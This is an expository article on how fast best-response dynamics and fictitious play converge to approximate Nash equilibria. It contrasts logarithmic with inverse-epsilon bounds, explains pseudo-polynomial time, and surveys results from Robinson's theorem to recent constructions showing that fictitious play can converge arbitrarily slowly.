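# Convergence rates of best-response dynamics: logarithmic bounds, inverse-epsilon bounds and pseudo-polynomial time

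## Best responses, approximate equilibria and two ways of counting steps

In game theory, best-response dynamics is a process in which players take turns switching to the strategy with the highest payoff against what the others are currently playing. If the process stops, it does so at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In many games it gets closer to an equilibrium without ever reaching one, so convergence is measured by the number of moves needed before the remaining error drops below some small number ε.

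Most of the proved bounds on this number are of two kinds. A logarithmic bound grows like log(1/ε) or a polynomial in it, while an inverse-ε bound grows like 1/ε or a fixed power of it. The two bounds are about 7 and 100 moves at an error of one percent, and about 40 and a trillion moves at an error of one part in a trillion.

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, distinguishes between logarithmic and 1/ε bounds. In *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, Ghosh and Goldberg (2023) proved a logarithmic bound for contests in which players spend effort to win shares of a prize. They write that a 1/ε bound would have been easier to prove, but it would give only pseudo-polynomial time, where log(1/ε) gives polynomial time, and is "generally less interesting from a complexity theory perspective". To see why, we need to define error in a game and then the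 length of ε as input to a computer.

### Games, best responses and equilibria

A game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of strategies and a payoff function. A strategy profile is a choice of one strategy per player, and each payoff function assigns a number to every profile. A player's best response is a strategy that gives that player the highest payoff against the other players' current strategies.

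A player may have several best responses or, in games with infinitely many strategies, none. In the contests of Ghosh and Goldberg, for example, each player receives a share of the prize proportional to effort. A player whose rivals all do nothing can take the whole prize with any positive effort, and so can always do better by halving that effort. Ghosh and Goldberg avoid this problem by assuming that the player responds with a tiny fixed effort in this case.

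A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Some games have no such profile. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser could have won by showing the other side.

Letting players randomise removes the difficulty. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's ordinary ("pure") strategies. A mixed Nash equilibrium is a profile of mixed strategies in which no player can raise their expected payoff by deviating alone. In the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, both players toss fair coins. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one mixed equilibrium, but his theorem does not provide a fast method for finding one.

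### What an error of ε means

An ε-equilibrium is a profile that falls short of equilibrium by at most ε. Write uᵢ(x) for the payoff of player i at the profile x, and brᵢ(x) for the most that player i could get by deviating alone. The additive definition requires, for every player,

uᵢ(x) ≥ brᵢ(x) − ε.

The relative definition, which Ghosh and Goldberg use, requires instead

uᵢ(x) ≥ (1 − ε) · brᵢ(x).

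From here on, "ε-equilibrium" without a qualifier means the additive kind. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) compares it with a stricter notion, the well-supported ε-equilibrium, in which every strategy that a player uses with positive probability must give a payoff within ε of the best available. The ordinary definition allows a player to use a terrible strategy with probability ε if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, because doing so loses the player at most ε. One can still turn an ordinary ε-equilibrium into a well-supported one with a larger error, on the order of √ε times the number of players.

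All of these definitions measure how much a player could gain, not how far the profile is from an exact equilibrium. Suppose a single player has two strategies, with payoffs 1 and 1 − ε, where ε > 0. Playing the second is an ε-equilibrium however small ε is, but the only exact equilibrium is to play the first.

An additive ε also means little unless the units are known. If players can gain at most one cent by deviating, the profile is a 0.01-equilibrium with payoffs in dollars but only a 1-equilibrium with payoffs in cents. The best responses and exact equilibria are the same in both versions. *Multi-Leader Congestion Games with an Adversary* (2021) uses scaling to show that no constant ε can guarantee an additive approximate equilibrium for a whole class of games, some of which have no exact pure equilibrium. Multiplying all cost coefficients and the adversary's budget by the same factor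 multiplies every player's cost by that factor. In a game without a pure equilibrium, some player can always gain by deviating, and a large enough factor makes that gain larger than any ε chosen beforehand.

The usual remedy is to fix the scale first. For two-player games, the convention is to shift and rescale the payoffs so that they all lie between 0 and 1. *On Tightness of Tsaknakis-Spirakis Descent Methods for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2021) notes that this does not change the exact equilibria. With more players, choosing the scale takes some judgement. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each of several neighbours and adds up the payoffs, so a player with ten neighbours can have ten times as much at stake as a player with one. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2014) describes dividing each player's payoffs by the number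 of neighbours, but also describes the weakness of this rule, which is that it assumes every two-player game uses the full range from 0 to 1. A single ε for all players makes sense only if their payoffs are on the same scale, and *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (2016) treats this as an assumption that is hard to avoid.

The relative definition does not depend on the units of payoff, because multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant multiplies both sides of the inequality by that constant. Adding a constant to all payoffs, however, changes the relative error. A player who gets 1 and could get 2 is off by half, but if every payoff rises by 100, the same player gets 101 out of a possible 102, an error of just under one percent. When payoffs are negative, even an exact equilibrium can violate the definition. If the equilibrium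 payoff is −1, the condition becomes −1 ≥ −1 + ε, which is false. The relative form therefore suits games whose payoffs (or costs) have a natural zero and all have the same sign.

### Best-response dynamics and fictitious play

Best-response dynamics starts from some profile and lets players, usually one at a time, switch to a best response to the others' current strategies. Two players alternate, since a player who has just moved cannot improve by moving again. With three or more players, a rule must determine who moves next, and the number of steps can depend on that rule. Ghosh and Goldberg select the mover at random. They require every player except the last mover to have some minimum probability of selection, because a player who never moves can keep the others from ever reaching an equilibrium.

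The process can also cycle. In matching pennies, the first player wants the coins to match and the second wants them to differ. Suppose both show heads. The second switches to tails, the first follows, the second switches back to heads, and the first follows again, so after four moves both show heads again.

In fictitious play, which is easily confused with best-response dynamics, each player best-responds to the average of the opponents' past play instead of to their current strategies. In matching pennies, the players never stop switching sides, but their runs grow longer and the proportion of heads in each player's history converges to one half.

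Ghosh and Goldberg show that best-response dynamics can cycle forever when two contestants have sufficiently unequal costs, whereas fictitious play converges in every two-player contest of this type. A bound on the number of steps for one process therefore does not carry over to the other.

Proofs that best-response dynamics converges often use a potential function, a single function of the whole profile that improves with every improving move (or, in weaker versions, with every best response). The error is then the distance of the potential from its optimum, and the convergence rate depends on how much of the remaining error each step removes.

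### Two recurrences

Let eₜ be the error after t steps. In the first case each step removes half of it:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ/2.

If each step halves the error, a starting error of 1 falls to 2⁻ᵗ after t steps and reaches ε after log₂(1/ε) steps. More generally, if each step removes a fraction q of the error, about (1/q) · ln(e₀/ε) steps are enough, where e₀ is the starting error and ln is the natural logarithm. The starting error has little effect on this bound because it is inside the logarithm, but the factor 1/q can make the bound very large when q is tiny.

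In the second case each step removes an amount equal to the square of the error:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − eₜ².

Start this one at 1/2 (from 1, the first step would remove everything). The errors run 0.5, 0.25, 0.1875, 0.152, and the progress is already slowing. To see how fast the sequence falls, look at the reciprocal of the error. A line of algebra gives

1/eₜ₊₁ = 1/eₜ + 1/(1 − eₜ).

As the error shrinks, the last term approaches 1, so the reciprocal of the error grows by about one per step. The error after t steps is therefore about 1/t, and reaching ε takes about 1/ε steps. If each step instead removes k times the square of the error, reaching ε takes about 1/(kε) steps.

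| Target error ε | Steps if each step halves the error | Steps if each step removes the square of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰, about a thousandth | 10 | about a thousand |
| 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth | 20 | about a million |
| 2⁻⁴⁰, about a trillionth | 40 | about a trillion |

The gap arises because each step of the second process reduces the error by an amount proportional to the error's square. At an error of one thousandth, a step removes only a millionth. Halving that error takes about a thousand steps, and halving it again takes another two thousand.

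The halving process needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more steps for each additional correct decimal digit, however many it already has. For the other process, each new digit multiplies the total number of steps by ten. At a million steps per second, that process takes about thirteen days to reach an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ and about thirty-six years to reach 2⁻⁵⁰, which the halving process reaches in fifty steps.

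Both patterns are common in optimisation, where much of this analysis comes from. *Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming* (Nemirovski, 1994) opens with bisection, the textbook case of halving. The task is to minimise a convex (bowl-shaped) function on an interval, knowing only that its values lie between 0 and V. Each step checks the slope at the midpoint and discards the right half if the function is rising there, or the left half if it is falling, because the minimum lies in the other half. About log₂(V/ε) steps bring the value within ε of the minimum. V corresponds to the payoff scale in games. The number of steps depends only on the ratio V/ε, and an error of at most V is trivial because every point in the interval achieves it.

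Bisection has a limitation with a parallel in games. The search points approach the minimiser at a rate of 2⁻ᵗ, but this does not guarantee any rate for the function values. Nemirovski gives an example of a function that looks linear until the last step but rises steeply at the final search point, where its value is about V/2 above the minimum. The guarantee holds for the best point seen so far, so one has to keep that point rather than the last one.

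*Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization* (Nesterov, 2012) uses the second recurrence to explain why a plain gradient method, which repeatedly steps downhill on a smooth convex function, has an error of order 1/t after t steps. Each step lowers the function's value by at least a constant times the square of the remaining error. Nesterov compares this to the differential equation a′ = −a², whose solution behaves like 1/t.

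Optimisation researchers call the logarithmic case "linear convergence" because the number of correct digits grows linearly with the number of steps. They call the inverse-ε case "sublinear". The names confuse newcomers because linear convergence is the faster of the two.

### Input size and pseudo-polynomial time

We can see that 40 is better than a trillion without complexity theory, but we need the theory to describe how the running time grows with the length of the input.

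The input size of a problem is the number of bits needed to write it down. Here, the input is the game and ε. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the input size. (Strongly polynomial time, which will matter for linear programming, also requires that the number of arithmetic operations not depend on how many digits the numbers have.) In binary, k digits are enough to write any whole number below 2ᵏ. The number ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ is a binary fraction with forty digits after the point, and in general ε takes about log₂(1/ε) digits. If ε has k digits, a logarithmic bound is therefore about k steps, or a polynomial in k, while an inverse-ε bound is about 2ᵏ steps. The inverse-ε bound grows exponentially, doubling with each extra digit of ε. A bound that uses a power of 1/ε, such as its square root, is still exponential, since 2 to the power k/2 is also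 exponential in k.

An algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time if its running time is at most a polynomial in the input size and the values of the numbers in the input. The standard example is the knapsack problem, which has n items, each with a weight and a value, and a bag that can carry a total weight W. All the numbers are whole, and the aim is to pack as much value as possible.

Dynamic programming solves the knapsack problem by working through small cases first and storing the answers in a table. The entry for i and w holds the best value attainable with the first i items in a bag of capacity w. Computing it takes one comparison, based on earlier entries, between leaving item i out and including it with the best packing of the remaining capacity. With n items and capacity W, the table has about n · W entries, so a hundred items and a capacity of one thousand require about a hundred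 thousand comparisons. Raising the capacity to a trillion increases this to about a hundred trillion, although the capacity has grown only from ten binary digits to forty.

The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Such an algorithm exists only if P = NP. Whether P = NP was still open in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he believes the two classes differ and does not expect to live to see a proof. As far as anyone knows, then, a better algorithm will not remove the dependence on W.

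The gap between pseudo-polynomial and polynomial time is harmless when the numbers are small, as they are in many applications. It also disappears when the input is in unary notation, which writes a number as that many strokes, so that the number's length equals its value. The two kinds of running time then coincide because the input is longer, although the algorithm is no faster.

The same holds for ε. If ε is fixed at one percent, then 1/ε is the constant 100, and an inverse-ε bound is asymptotically no worse than a logarithmic one. If ε is given in unary, the inverse-ε bound is polynomial by definition. The distinction matters when ε is given in binary and needs to be very small, often because a close enough approximate solution can be used to find an exact one.

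A fixed ε can also be small relative to the payoffs, as an example from Ghosh and Goldberg shows. They measure payoffs in units of effort, so that the prize is worth 1/c, where c is the cost of one unit of effort relative to the prize. If the prize is worth a trillion units, an equilibrium up to an additive error of 1 allows an error of only a trillionth of the prize. An inverse-ε bound then allows about 1/c, or a trillion, steps, even though writing down c takes only about forty binary digits.

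A fully polynomial approximation scheme is a compromise between an exact polynomial-time algorithm and a pseudo-polynomial one. It takes ε as an additional input and returns a solution within a relative error of ε, in time polynomial in the input size and in 1/ε. Knapsack has such a scheme, which turns the table around to store, for every total value, the least weight that achieves it. If every item fits in the bag by itself and the most valuable one is worth v, the totals go up to n · v and the table has about n² · v entries. The scheme then rounds every value down to a multiple of ε · v/n and counts in those multiples, so the largest value is at most n/ε and the table has only about n³/ε entries. Each item loses less than ε · v/n in the rounding, so a packing of at most n items loses less than ε · v. This is at most a fraction ε of the best total, because the most valuable item alone is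 worth v.

The scheme's running time grows in proportion to 1/ε, and for knapsack this probably cannot be reduced to log(1/ε). If ε is just below 1/(n · v), the permitted loss is less than 1, and because all the values are whole numbers, the scheme must find the exact optimum. This takes about n⁴ · v operations, which is pseudo-polynomial again. If the running time grew only with log(1/ε), finding the optimum would take time polynomial in n and the number of digits of v. P would then equal NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

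Nesterov compares these classes on one slide. Let n be the dimension of the problem and ‖A‖ the magnitude of the numbers in its data. In combinatorial problems, a pseudo-polynomial method has complexity polynomial in n times ‖A‖. The complexity of a fully polynomial approximation scheme is a polynomial in n times powers of 1/ε and ln ‖A‖, and that of a polynomial method is a polynomial in n times a power of ln ‖A‖ alone. In continuous problems, the complexity of sublinear methods depends on powers of both 1/ε and ‖A‖, while that of polynomial methods depends on ln(‖A‖/ε). Both settings apply to best-response dynamics, because some games have finitely many strategies and others have a continuum.

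### Steps, the cost of a step, and what a bound proves

Running time depends on how long each step takes as well as on the number of steps. Nemirovski counts only calls to an "oracle" that returns the value and slope of the function at a point, and he deliberately puts no limit on how much computation a method does with the answers. In a game, the corresponding operation is computing a best response. With an explicit table of payoffs, this means trying each strategy in turn. In the lottery contests, there is a formula with one square root. But if a player's strategies are the possible ways of packing a knapsack, computing a single best response is already NP-hard, so even forty steps may take a very long time. Numbers can also grow. If exact arithmetic doubles the length of the fractions at every step, a single number is about a trillion digits long after forty steps. A logarithmic bound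 gives a polynomial-time method only when each step is fast, the numbers stay short, and the bound contains no other exponentially large quantity, such as one produced by a very small q in the first recurrence.

An upper bound also differs from the true rate, because the process may need far fewer steps than the bound allows. In lottery contests, the potential function that Ghosh and Goldberg use yields a 1/ε bound fairly easily. A closer analysis of the function's shape, in the region where the process spends enough of its time, improves the bound to log(1/ε) for the same dynamics.

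Even the better bound may not be tight. For n ≥ 3 identical players selected at random with equal probability, the upper bound grows with ε like n · log(1/ε), while the part of their lower bound that depends on ε grows only like log log(1/ε). At ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, log(1/ε) is 40 and log log(1/ε) is about 5. Their simulations are decent evidence that the upper bound is the accurate one, but they don't close the gap. For bisection, the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor, because Nemirovski proves that any method that learns only values and slopes needs more than (1/5) · log₂(V/ε) − 1 calls in the worst case.

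That last result applies to every method of a certain type, so it is much stronger than a lower bound for a single process. On smooth convex functions, the plain gradient method has an error of order 1/t after t steps. Nesterov also presents a method that uses the same information but keeps a running model built from all of it so far, and its error is of order 1/t². Apart from constants, this method reaches an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ in about a million steps, while the bound for the plain method guarantees that error only after about a trillion. A process can therefore be slow on a problem that another method solves quickly, and there is no particular reason to expect best responses to be the quickest method.

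## Fictitious play since 1951: how slowly averaged best responses converge

George W. Brown proposed fictitious play in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation to solve zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it always converges in these games. Working out how fast it converges took another 75 years. Every zero-sum game has an inverse-ε bound, but a construction from November 2026 implies that no single power of 1/ε is large enough for all of them.

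### Brown's procedure in rock-paper-scissors

Both players move in every round. To find a best response to the average of the opponent's past moves, a player can keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned against those moves. The strategy with the highest total is the best response to the average, since dividing all totals by the number of rounds does not change their order.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and ties between totals go to rock first, then paper, then scissors. The two players face the same situation and follow the same rule, so they always make the same move. In round 1 all totals are zero and both play rock. Paper would have beaten rock, so both play paper in round 2. Each round of paper adds 1 to the total for scissors, which equals paper's total after round 3 and exceeds it after round 4.

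| Rounds | Both players show | Totals for rock, paper, scissors at the end | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |
| 2–4 | paper | −3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 5–9 | scissors | 2, −4, 2 | 0.44 |
| 10–16 | rock | 2, 3, −5 | 0.38 |
| 17–25 | paper | −7, 3, 4 | 0.32 |
| 26–36 | scissors | 4, −8, 4 | 0.22 |

The last column shows the duality gap, the usual measure of error in zero-sum games. It is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating from their average strategies. The gap is zero only at an equilibrium, and a gap of at most ε guarantees an ε-equilibrium. In this example, it equals twice the highest total divided by the number of rounds.

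The runs have lengths 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives formulas showing that the pattern continues forever. The runs get longer because a strategy that has fallen behind needs time to catch up. When rock takes over in round 10, paper's total is −4, and it rises by one per round until it passes 2. In general, if the highest total is M, the next run lasts about 3M rounds.

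After r runs, r² rounds have passed, and the highest total rises by two every three runs. After t rounds the highest total is therefore about (2/3)√t, and the gap is about 4/(3√t). Reaching a gap of one percent takes about 18,000 rounds, and halving that gap takes four times as many.

### Robinson's theorem and Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's proof covers every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, however the players break ties. It is an induction that removes one row or column of the payoff table at a time. As Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, explain, unravelling the induction also gives a rate. If the players have m and n strategies, the gap after t rounds is at most a constant times

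t^(−1/(m+n−2)),

where the constant depends on the game.

If the gap after t rounds is C · t^(−1/p), it falls to ε after (C/ε)^p rounds, so each additional correct decimal digit multiplies the number of rounds by 10^p. In Robinson's bound, p is m + n − 2. This gives 4 for rock-paper-scissors, where the true value is 2, and 18 for a game with ten strategies per player.

In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap falls like t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, which would mean about 1/ε² rounds. Simulations supported this, and close relatives of fictitious play were later found to converge at the same rate. In 2010, Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein showed that the number of rounds before players use any equilibrium strategy can be exponential in the length of the game's description. This result did not refute the conjecture because, as Daskalakis and Pan point out, strategies outside the equilibrium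 can be nearly as good, so the gap can still shrink at Karlin's rate in the meantime.

The average strategies themselves need not converge to a point. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) studies games in which one player has a range of equilibrium strategies. In one example, that player has two strategies and can play the first with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 in equilibrium. Moon proves that in such games, if all the equilibrium strategies are fully mixed and the player starts without prior beliefs, the player's average strategy approaches the range but keeps moving and never converges to any one equilibrium strategy. Robinson's theorem guarantees only that the distance to the set of equilibria goes to zero.

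### Slow play through ties

Daskalakis and Pan refuted one version of Karlin's conjecture in 2014 with a simple game. Each player picks a number from 1 to n, and the column player pays the row player 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise, so the payoff matrix is the identity matrix. For n = 2, this is matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1.

The row player's best response is the number the column player has picked most often, and the column player's is the number the row player has picked least often. Let D be the column player's highest count minus the row player's lowest count. The gap is D/t. Ties are common in this game, and Daskalakis and Pan break them in whatever way makes D grow fastest.

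With two numbers, play runs in cycles. Each cycle lasts about 4D rounds and adds 2 to D, so D grows like √t and the gap falls like t^(−1/2), as Karlin expected.

Daskalakis and Pan extend the slow two-number game to three numbers by making it part of a longer cycle. At the start of a cycle, the row player has picked all three numbers equally often, while the column player has picked one number, say 3, more often than the others. For the next 3D rounds, the row player keeps picking 3 while the column player picks 1 and 2, until the column player's three counts are equal. The row player has now picked 1 and 2 less often than 3, so both players can play the slow two-number game with 1 and 2 for another 6D rounds. The row player's counts are then equal again, and a new cycle begins.

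A cycle therefore lasts 9D rounds, but the two-number game inside it increases D by an amount of order √D rather than by a constant. D then grows like t^(2/3), and the gap falls like t^(−1/3). Repeating the construction for four numbers, five numbers and so on gives a gap of order t^(−1/n), so reaching a gap of ε takes about ε^(−n) rounds. With ten numbers, each additional decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the number of rounds by ten billion.

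This disproved what Daskalakis and Pan call Karlin's strong conjecture, which allows any choice among tied best responses. The slow convergence depends on a tie-breaking rule that changes with the history of play. In their preliminary simulations with random tie-breaking, play still seemed to converge in about 1/ε² rounds.

*Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019; published at a conference in 2021) shows how much the tie-breaking rule matters. Each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. For every diagonal matrix with positive entries, including the identity matrix, the gap is then at most a constant times A/√t, where A is the largest entry. The bound does not depend on the number of strategies.

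Their proof divides play into pairs of phases. Each pair increases t times the gap by at most a constant, and lasts at least as many rounds as that quantity's value at the start of the pair. After s pairs, the quantity is at most of order s. Growing that fast takes about s² rounds, so after t rounds the quantity is at most of order √t, as in rock-paper-scissors. For the identity matrix, they also proved a lower bound on the gap of order 1/(n√t), so the exponent 1/2 cannot be improved.

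At this point it was reasonable to think that Karlin was right about any sensible version of fictitious play, as Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono argued.

### Slow play without ties

Wang refuted the weaker conjecture too, with a game of ten strategies per player in which no ties occur after the first round. The gap shrinks as t^(−1/3), so reaching an error of ε takes about ε^(−3) rounds.

Nine of the ten strategies form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and fictitious play visits the copies in turn. While the players use one copy, the totals of the next copy rise and those of the third fall. Wang chose the payoffs between copies so that the next one takes the lead when its totals are in the same relative position as at an earlier stage of ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The players then repeat the play from that stage.

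In the k-th visit, the players go through the moves of ordinary rock-paper-scissors from about round 36k² to about round 144k². The highest total in the ordinary game is about (2/3)√t, so this stretch raises it from about 4k to about 8k. After k visits, the highest total is about 2k² and the number of rounds is about 36k³. The gap is then about 1/(9k), which is of order t^(−1/3). The restarts slow convergence because the highest total grows more and more slowly in an uninterrupted game, and each restart returns play to a stage where it grows faster.

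Both players use the tenth strategy only in the first round, when all totals are zero and every strategy is a best response. Its payoffs give the other nine strategies their starting totals, with small offsets that prevent later ties.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extend this to every integer k ≥ 2. For each k, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the gap is of order t^(−1/k). The first move is again prescribed, and every later best response is unique. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and verified it in the proof checker Lean.

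The construction is recursive and starts from rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that after q phases of a game, the highest total is of order q^(k−1) and the number of rounds is of order q^k. The larger game contains one copy of this "parent" game. In the q-th phase of the larger game, the players go through a bundle of about q parent phases, roughly from phase q to phase 2q. They then go back and start the next bundle near parent phase q + 1, instead of continuing from 2q. Each bundle takes about q^k rounds and raises the highest total by about q^(k−1). After q bundles, the highest total is of order q^k and the number of rounds is of order q^(k+1), so the exponent of the gap drops from 1/k to 1/(k+1).

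Going back requires 2k + 3 new strategies. One becomes the best response only when a bundle is complete. Playing it starts a sequence of the other 2k + 2, called "reset" strategies. The first half of the sequence lowers the totals of all the parent strategies, and the second half raises them to the pattern needed for the next bundle.

The difficulty is that the payoffs must stay fixed while the runs keep getting longer. Because the game is symmetric between the players, the payoffs that make the reset strategies restore the parent's totals also determine how those strategies' own totals change during a bundle. Their totals must stay below the leader's total until the bundle ends and then take the lead in the right order. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono write the totals and run lengths as polynomials in q. This reduces the requirements to finitely many equations between coefficients, which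 they solve together.

The games are so small because each stage keeps only one copy of the parent. With several copies, as in Wang's three blocks, the number of strategies would grow exponentially with k.

| k | Strategies per player | Gap after t rounds | Rounds needed for ε | Rounds allowed by Robinson's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | ε^(−2) | ε^(−6) |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | ε^(−3) | ε^(−20) |
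| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | ε^(−4) | ε^(−38) |
| 5 | 31 | t^(−1/5) | ε^(−5) | ε^(−60) |
| 10 | 116 | t^(−1/10) | ε^(−10) | ε^(−230) |

The table leaves out constant factors, which depend on the game, so the theorem does not give the number of rounds a large game needs for an error of one percent. It shows how that number grows as ε shrinks, which rules out a bound of the form C · ε^(−p) with the same power p for all zero-sum games, even if C may depend on the game. For any proposed p, the game with k = p + 1 needs more rounds than the bound allows once ε is small enough.

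Fictitious play is therefore not even a pseudo-polynomial method for finding ε-equilibria of zero-sum games. A pseudo-polynomial bound would contain some highest power of 1/ε, and in a fixed game with a larger k, the number of rounds outgrows that bound as ε goes to zero.

For games of a fixed size, Robinson's theorem still gives an inverse-ε bound. With n strategies per player and a fixed tie-breaking rule, the worst-case exponent of 1/ε is at least of order √n and at most 2n − 2. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono leave open where it lies between these bounds. They also ask which properties of a game guarantee Karlin's rate. Besides positive diagonal matrices, the known examples are generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors, when both players start in the same way and break ties by the same rule.

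### One path on two clocks

Fictitious play has a continuous-time version that converges much faster, at least by one way of measuring time. Let xₙ be a player's average strategy after n rounds and b the next best response. Including b in the average changes it by

xₙ₊₁ − xₙ = (b − xₙ)/(n + 1).

The average moves towards the best response, in steps that shrink because each new round is a smaller part of the history. Sorin (2021), in *Dynamics in Games*, replaces the steps with continuous motion:

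dX/dt = (b − X)/t.

Now measure time on a different clock, s = ln t, and write Z(s) = X(eˢ). By the chain rule, dZ/ds is eˢ times the derivative of X at time eˢ. The factor eˢ cancels the 1/t, leaving

dZ/ds = b − Z.

This is continuous best-response dynamics, in which the players move towards their best responses at a constant rate. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat state the same equivalence in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*. The two processes follow the same path of strategies, but on different time scales.

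The rate of convergence takes a short calculation. Suppose that for a while the row player's best response is i and the column player's is j, and let a be the row player's payoff when they play i against j. Let u be what i earns against the column player's current mixed strategy, and v what the row player's current mixed strategy earns against j. The gap is u − v. As the players move towards i and j, both u and v move towards a, at rates a − u and a − v. The gap therefore changes at the rate

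(a − u) − (a − v) = −(u − v).

The gap shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, so it falls like e^(−s), which equals 1/t because s = ln t. The gap does not jump when a player switches to a new best response, because the old and new ones are tied at that moment.

According to Daskalakis and Pan, Harris (1998) proved the 1/t rate for zero-sum games in *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play*. This rate is exponential when time is measured as log t. *Entropic mean-field min-max problems via Best Response flow* (2023) states the exponential rate as a known theorem and proves a similar rate for games with infinitely many strategies. Convergence on this time scale is also exponential in almost every potential game, according to *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2017).

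An error of 2⁻⁴⁰ thus takes about a trillion units of time on the first clock and about 28 on the second. A computer has to follow the same path on either clock, so the logarithmic time on the second does not mean less computation than the inverse-ε time on the first. In continuous rock-paper-scissors, the highest total M stays constant once the cycle is under way. On the first clock, each run then lasts 3M and the gap is 2M/t, so the players switch strategies about 2/(3ε) times before the gap reaches ε. For 2⁻⁴⁰, that is about 730 billion switches. The same switches fit into about 28 units of time on the second clock because the runs become extremely short.

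Large steps on the second clock do not help either. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) prove in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* that moving the players a fixed fraction η of the way to their best responses multiplies the gap by exactly 1 − η as long as the best responses stay the same. A constant η would then give roughly the halving process from the previous section. Near a mixed equilibrium, though, the best responses soon change, and a step of size η overshoots. The process cannot stay much closer to the equilibrium than η, so η has to be about as small as ε. Covering ln(1/ε) units of time therefore takes at least about (1/ε) · ln(1/ε) steps.

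Overshooting also explains why ordinary fictitious play is slower than its continuous version. In the table for rock-paper-scissors, the highest total rises when the players switch, because they can switch only at the end of a round. In continuous time they switch at the moment of a tie, so the total does not rise. Markakis and Santorinaios write that Harris expected the discrete process to be as fast as the continuous one, which turned out to be wrong.

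Markakis and Santorinaios's own method chooses each step size to make the gap as small as possible. Without a minimum step size, it can get stuck in rock-paper-scissors after a single step. Both players start with rock and move two thirds of the way to paper, where paper and scissors are equally good responses. If they choose paper again, no further step in that direction reduces the gap. With a small minimum step, Markakis and Santorinaios prove a gap of order 1/T after T steps, which is still an inverse-ε bound, with a constant that depends on the game.

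### Potential games

Fictitious play also converges in potential games, as Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996, but it can take extremely long. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, construct games in which two players always receive the same payoff, so that the payoff itself is a potential function. With six strategies per player, the payoffs are:

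| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers from 1 to 11 spiral from the bottom left corner to the only equilibrium, near the centre. In best-response dynamics, the players move along the spiral one number at a time and reach the equilibrium after ten moves.

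Fictitious play follows the same spiral, but more slowly, because players compare the total payoffs each strategy would have earned over all past rounds. Suppose a player's current strategy pays v per round and has a total of L, while the next one along the spiral would pay v + 1 but has a total of zero. The new strategy gains on the old one by 1 per round, so it catches up after L rounds. By then, both totals are (v + 1) · L, and the next strategy has to catch up with this larger total. If the first tie goes to column 1, the players spend about 6 rounds at the payoff of 3, then 24 at 4, 120 at 5 and 720 at 6. These numbers are factorials, and the players first reach the payoff of 11 after about four million rounds.

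Panageas and colleagues prove that with n strategies per player and a small enough ε, fictitious play needs at least on the order of 4ⁿ · ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴ rounds to find an ε-equilibrium, regardless of how the players break ties. For n = 20 that is about 10³⁰ rounds, while best-response dynamics needs 38 moves from the same corner. The number of strategies causes this slowness, and a larger ε would help only if it admitted profiles far from the equilibrium.

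With more players, convergence can be even slower. In *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) construct an n-player potential game with only two strategies per player in which fictitious play takes a doubly exponential number of rounds, at least 2^(c·2ⁿ) for some constant c > 0, to reach an error of 2⁻ⁿ.

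### Comparison with no-regret learning

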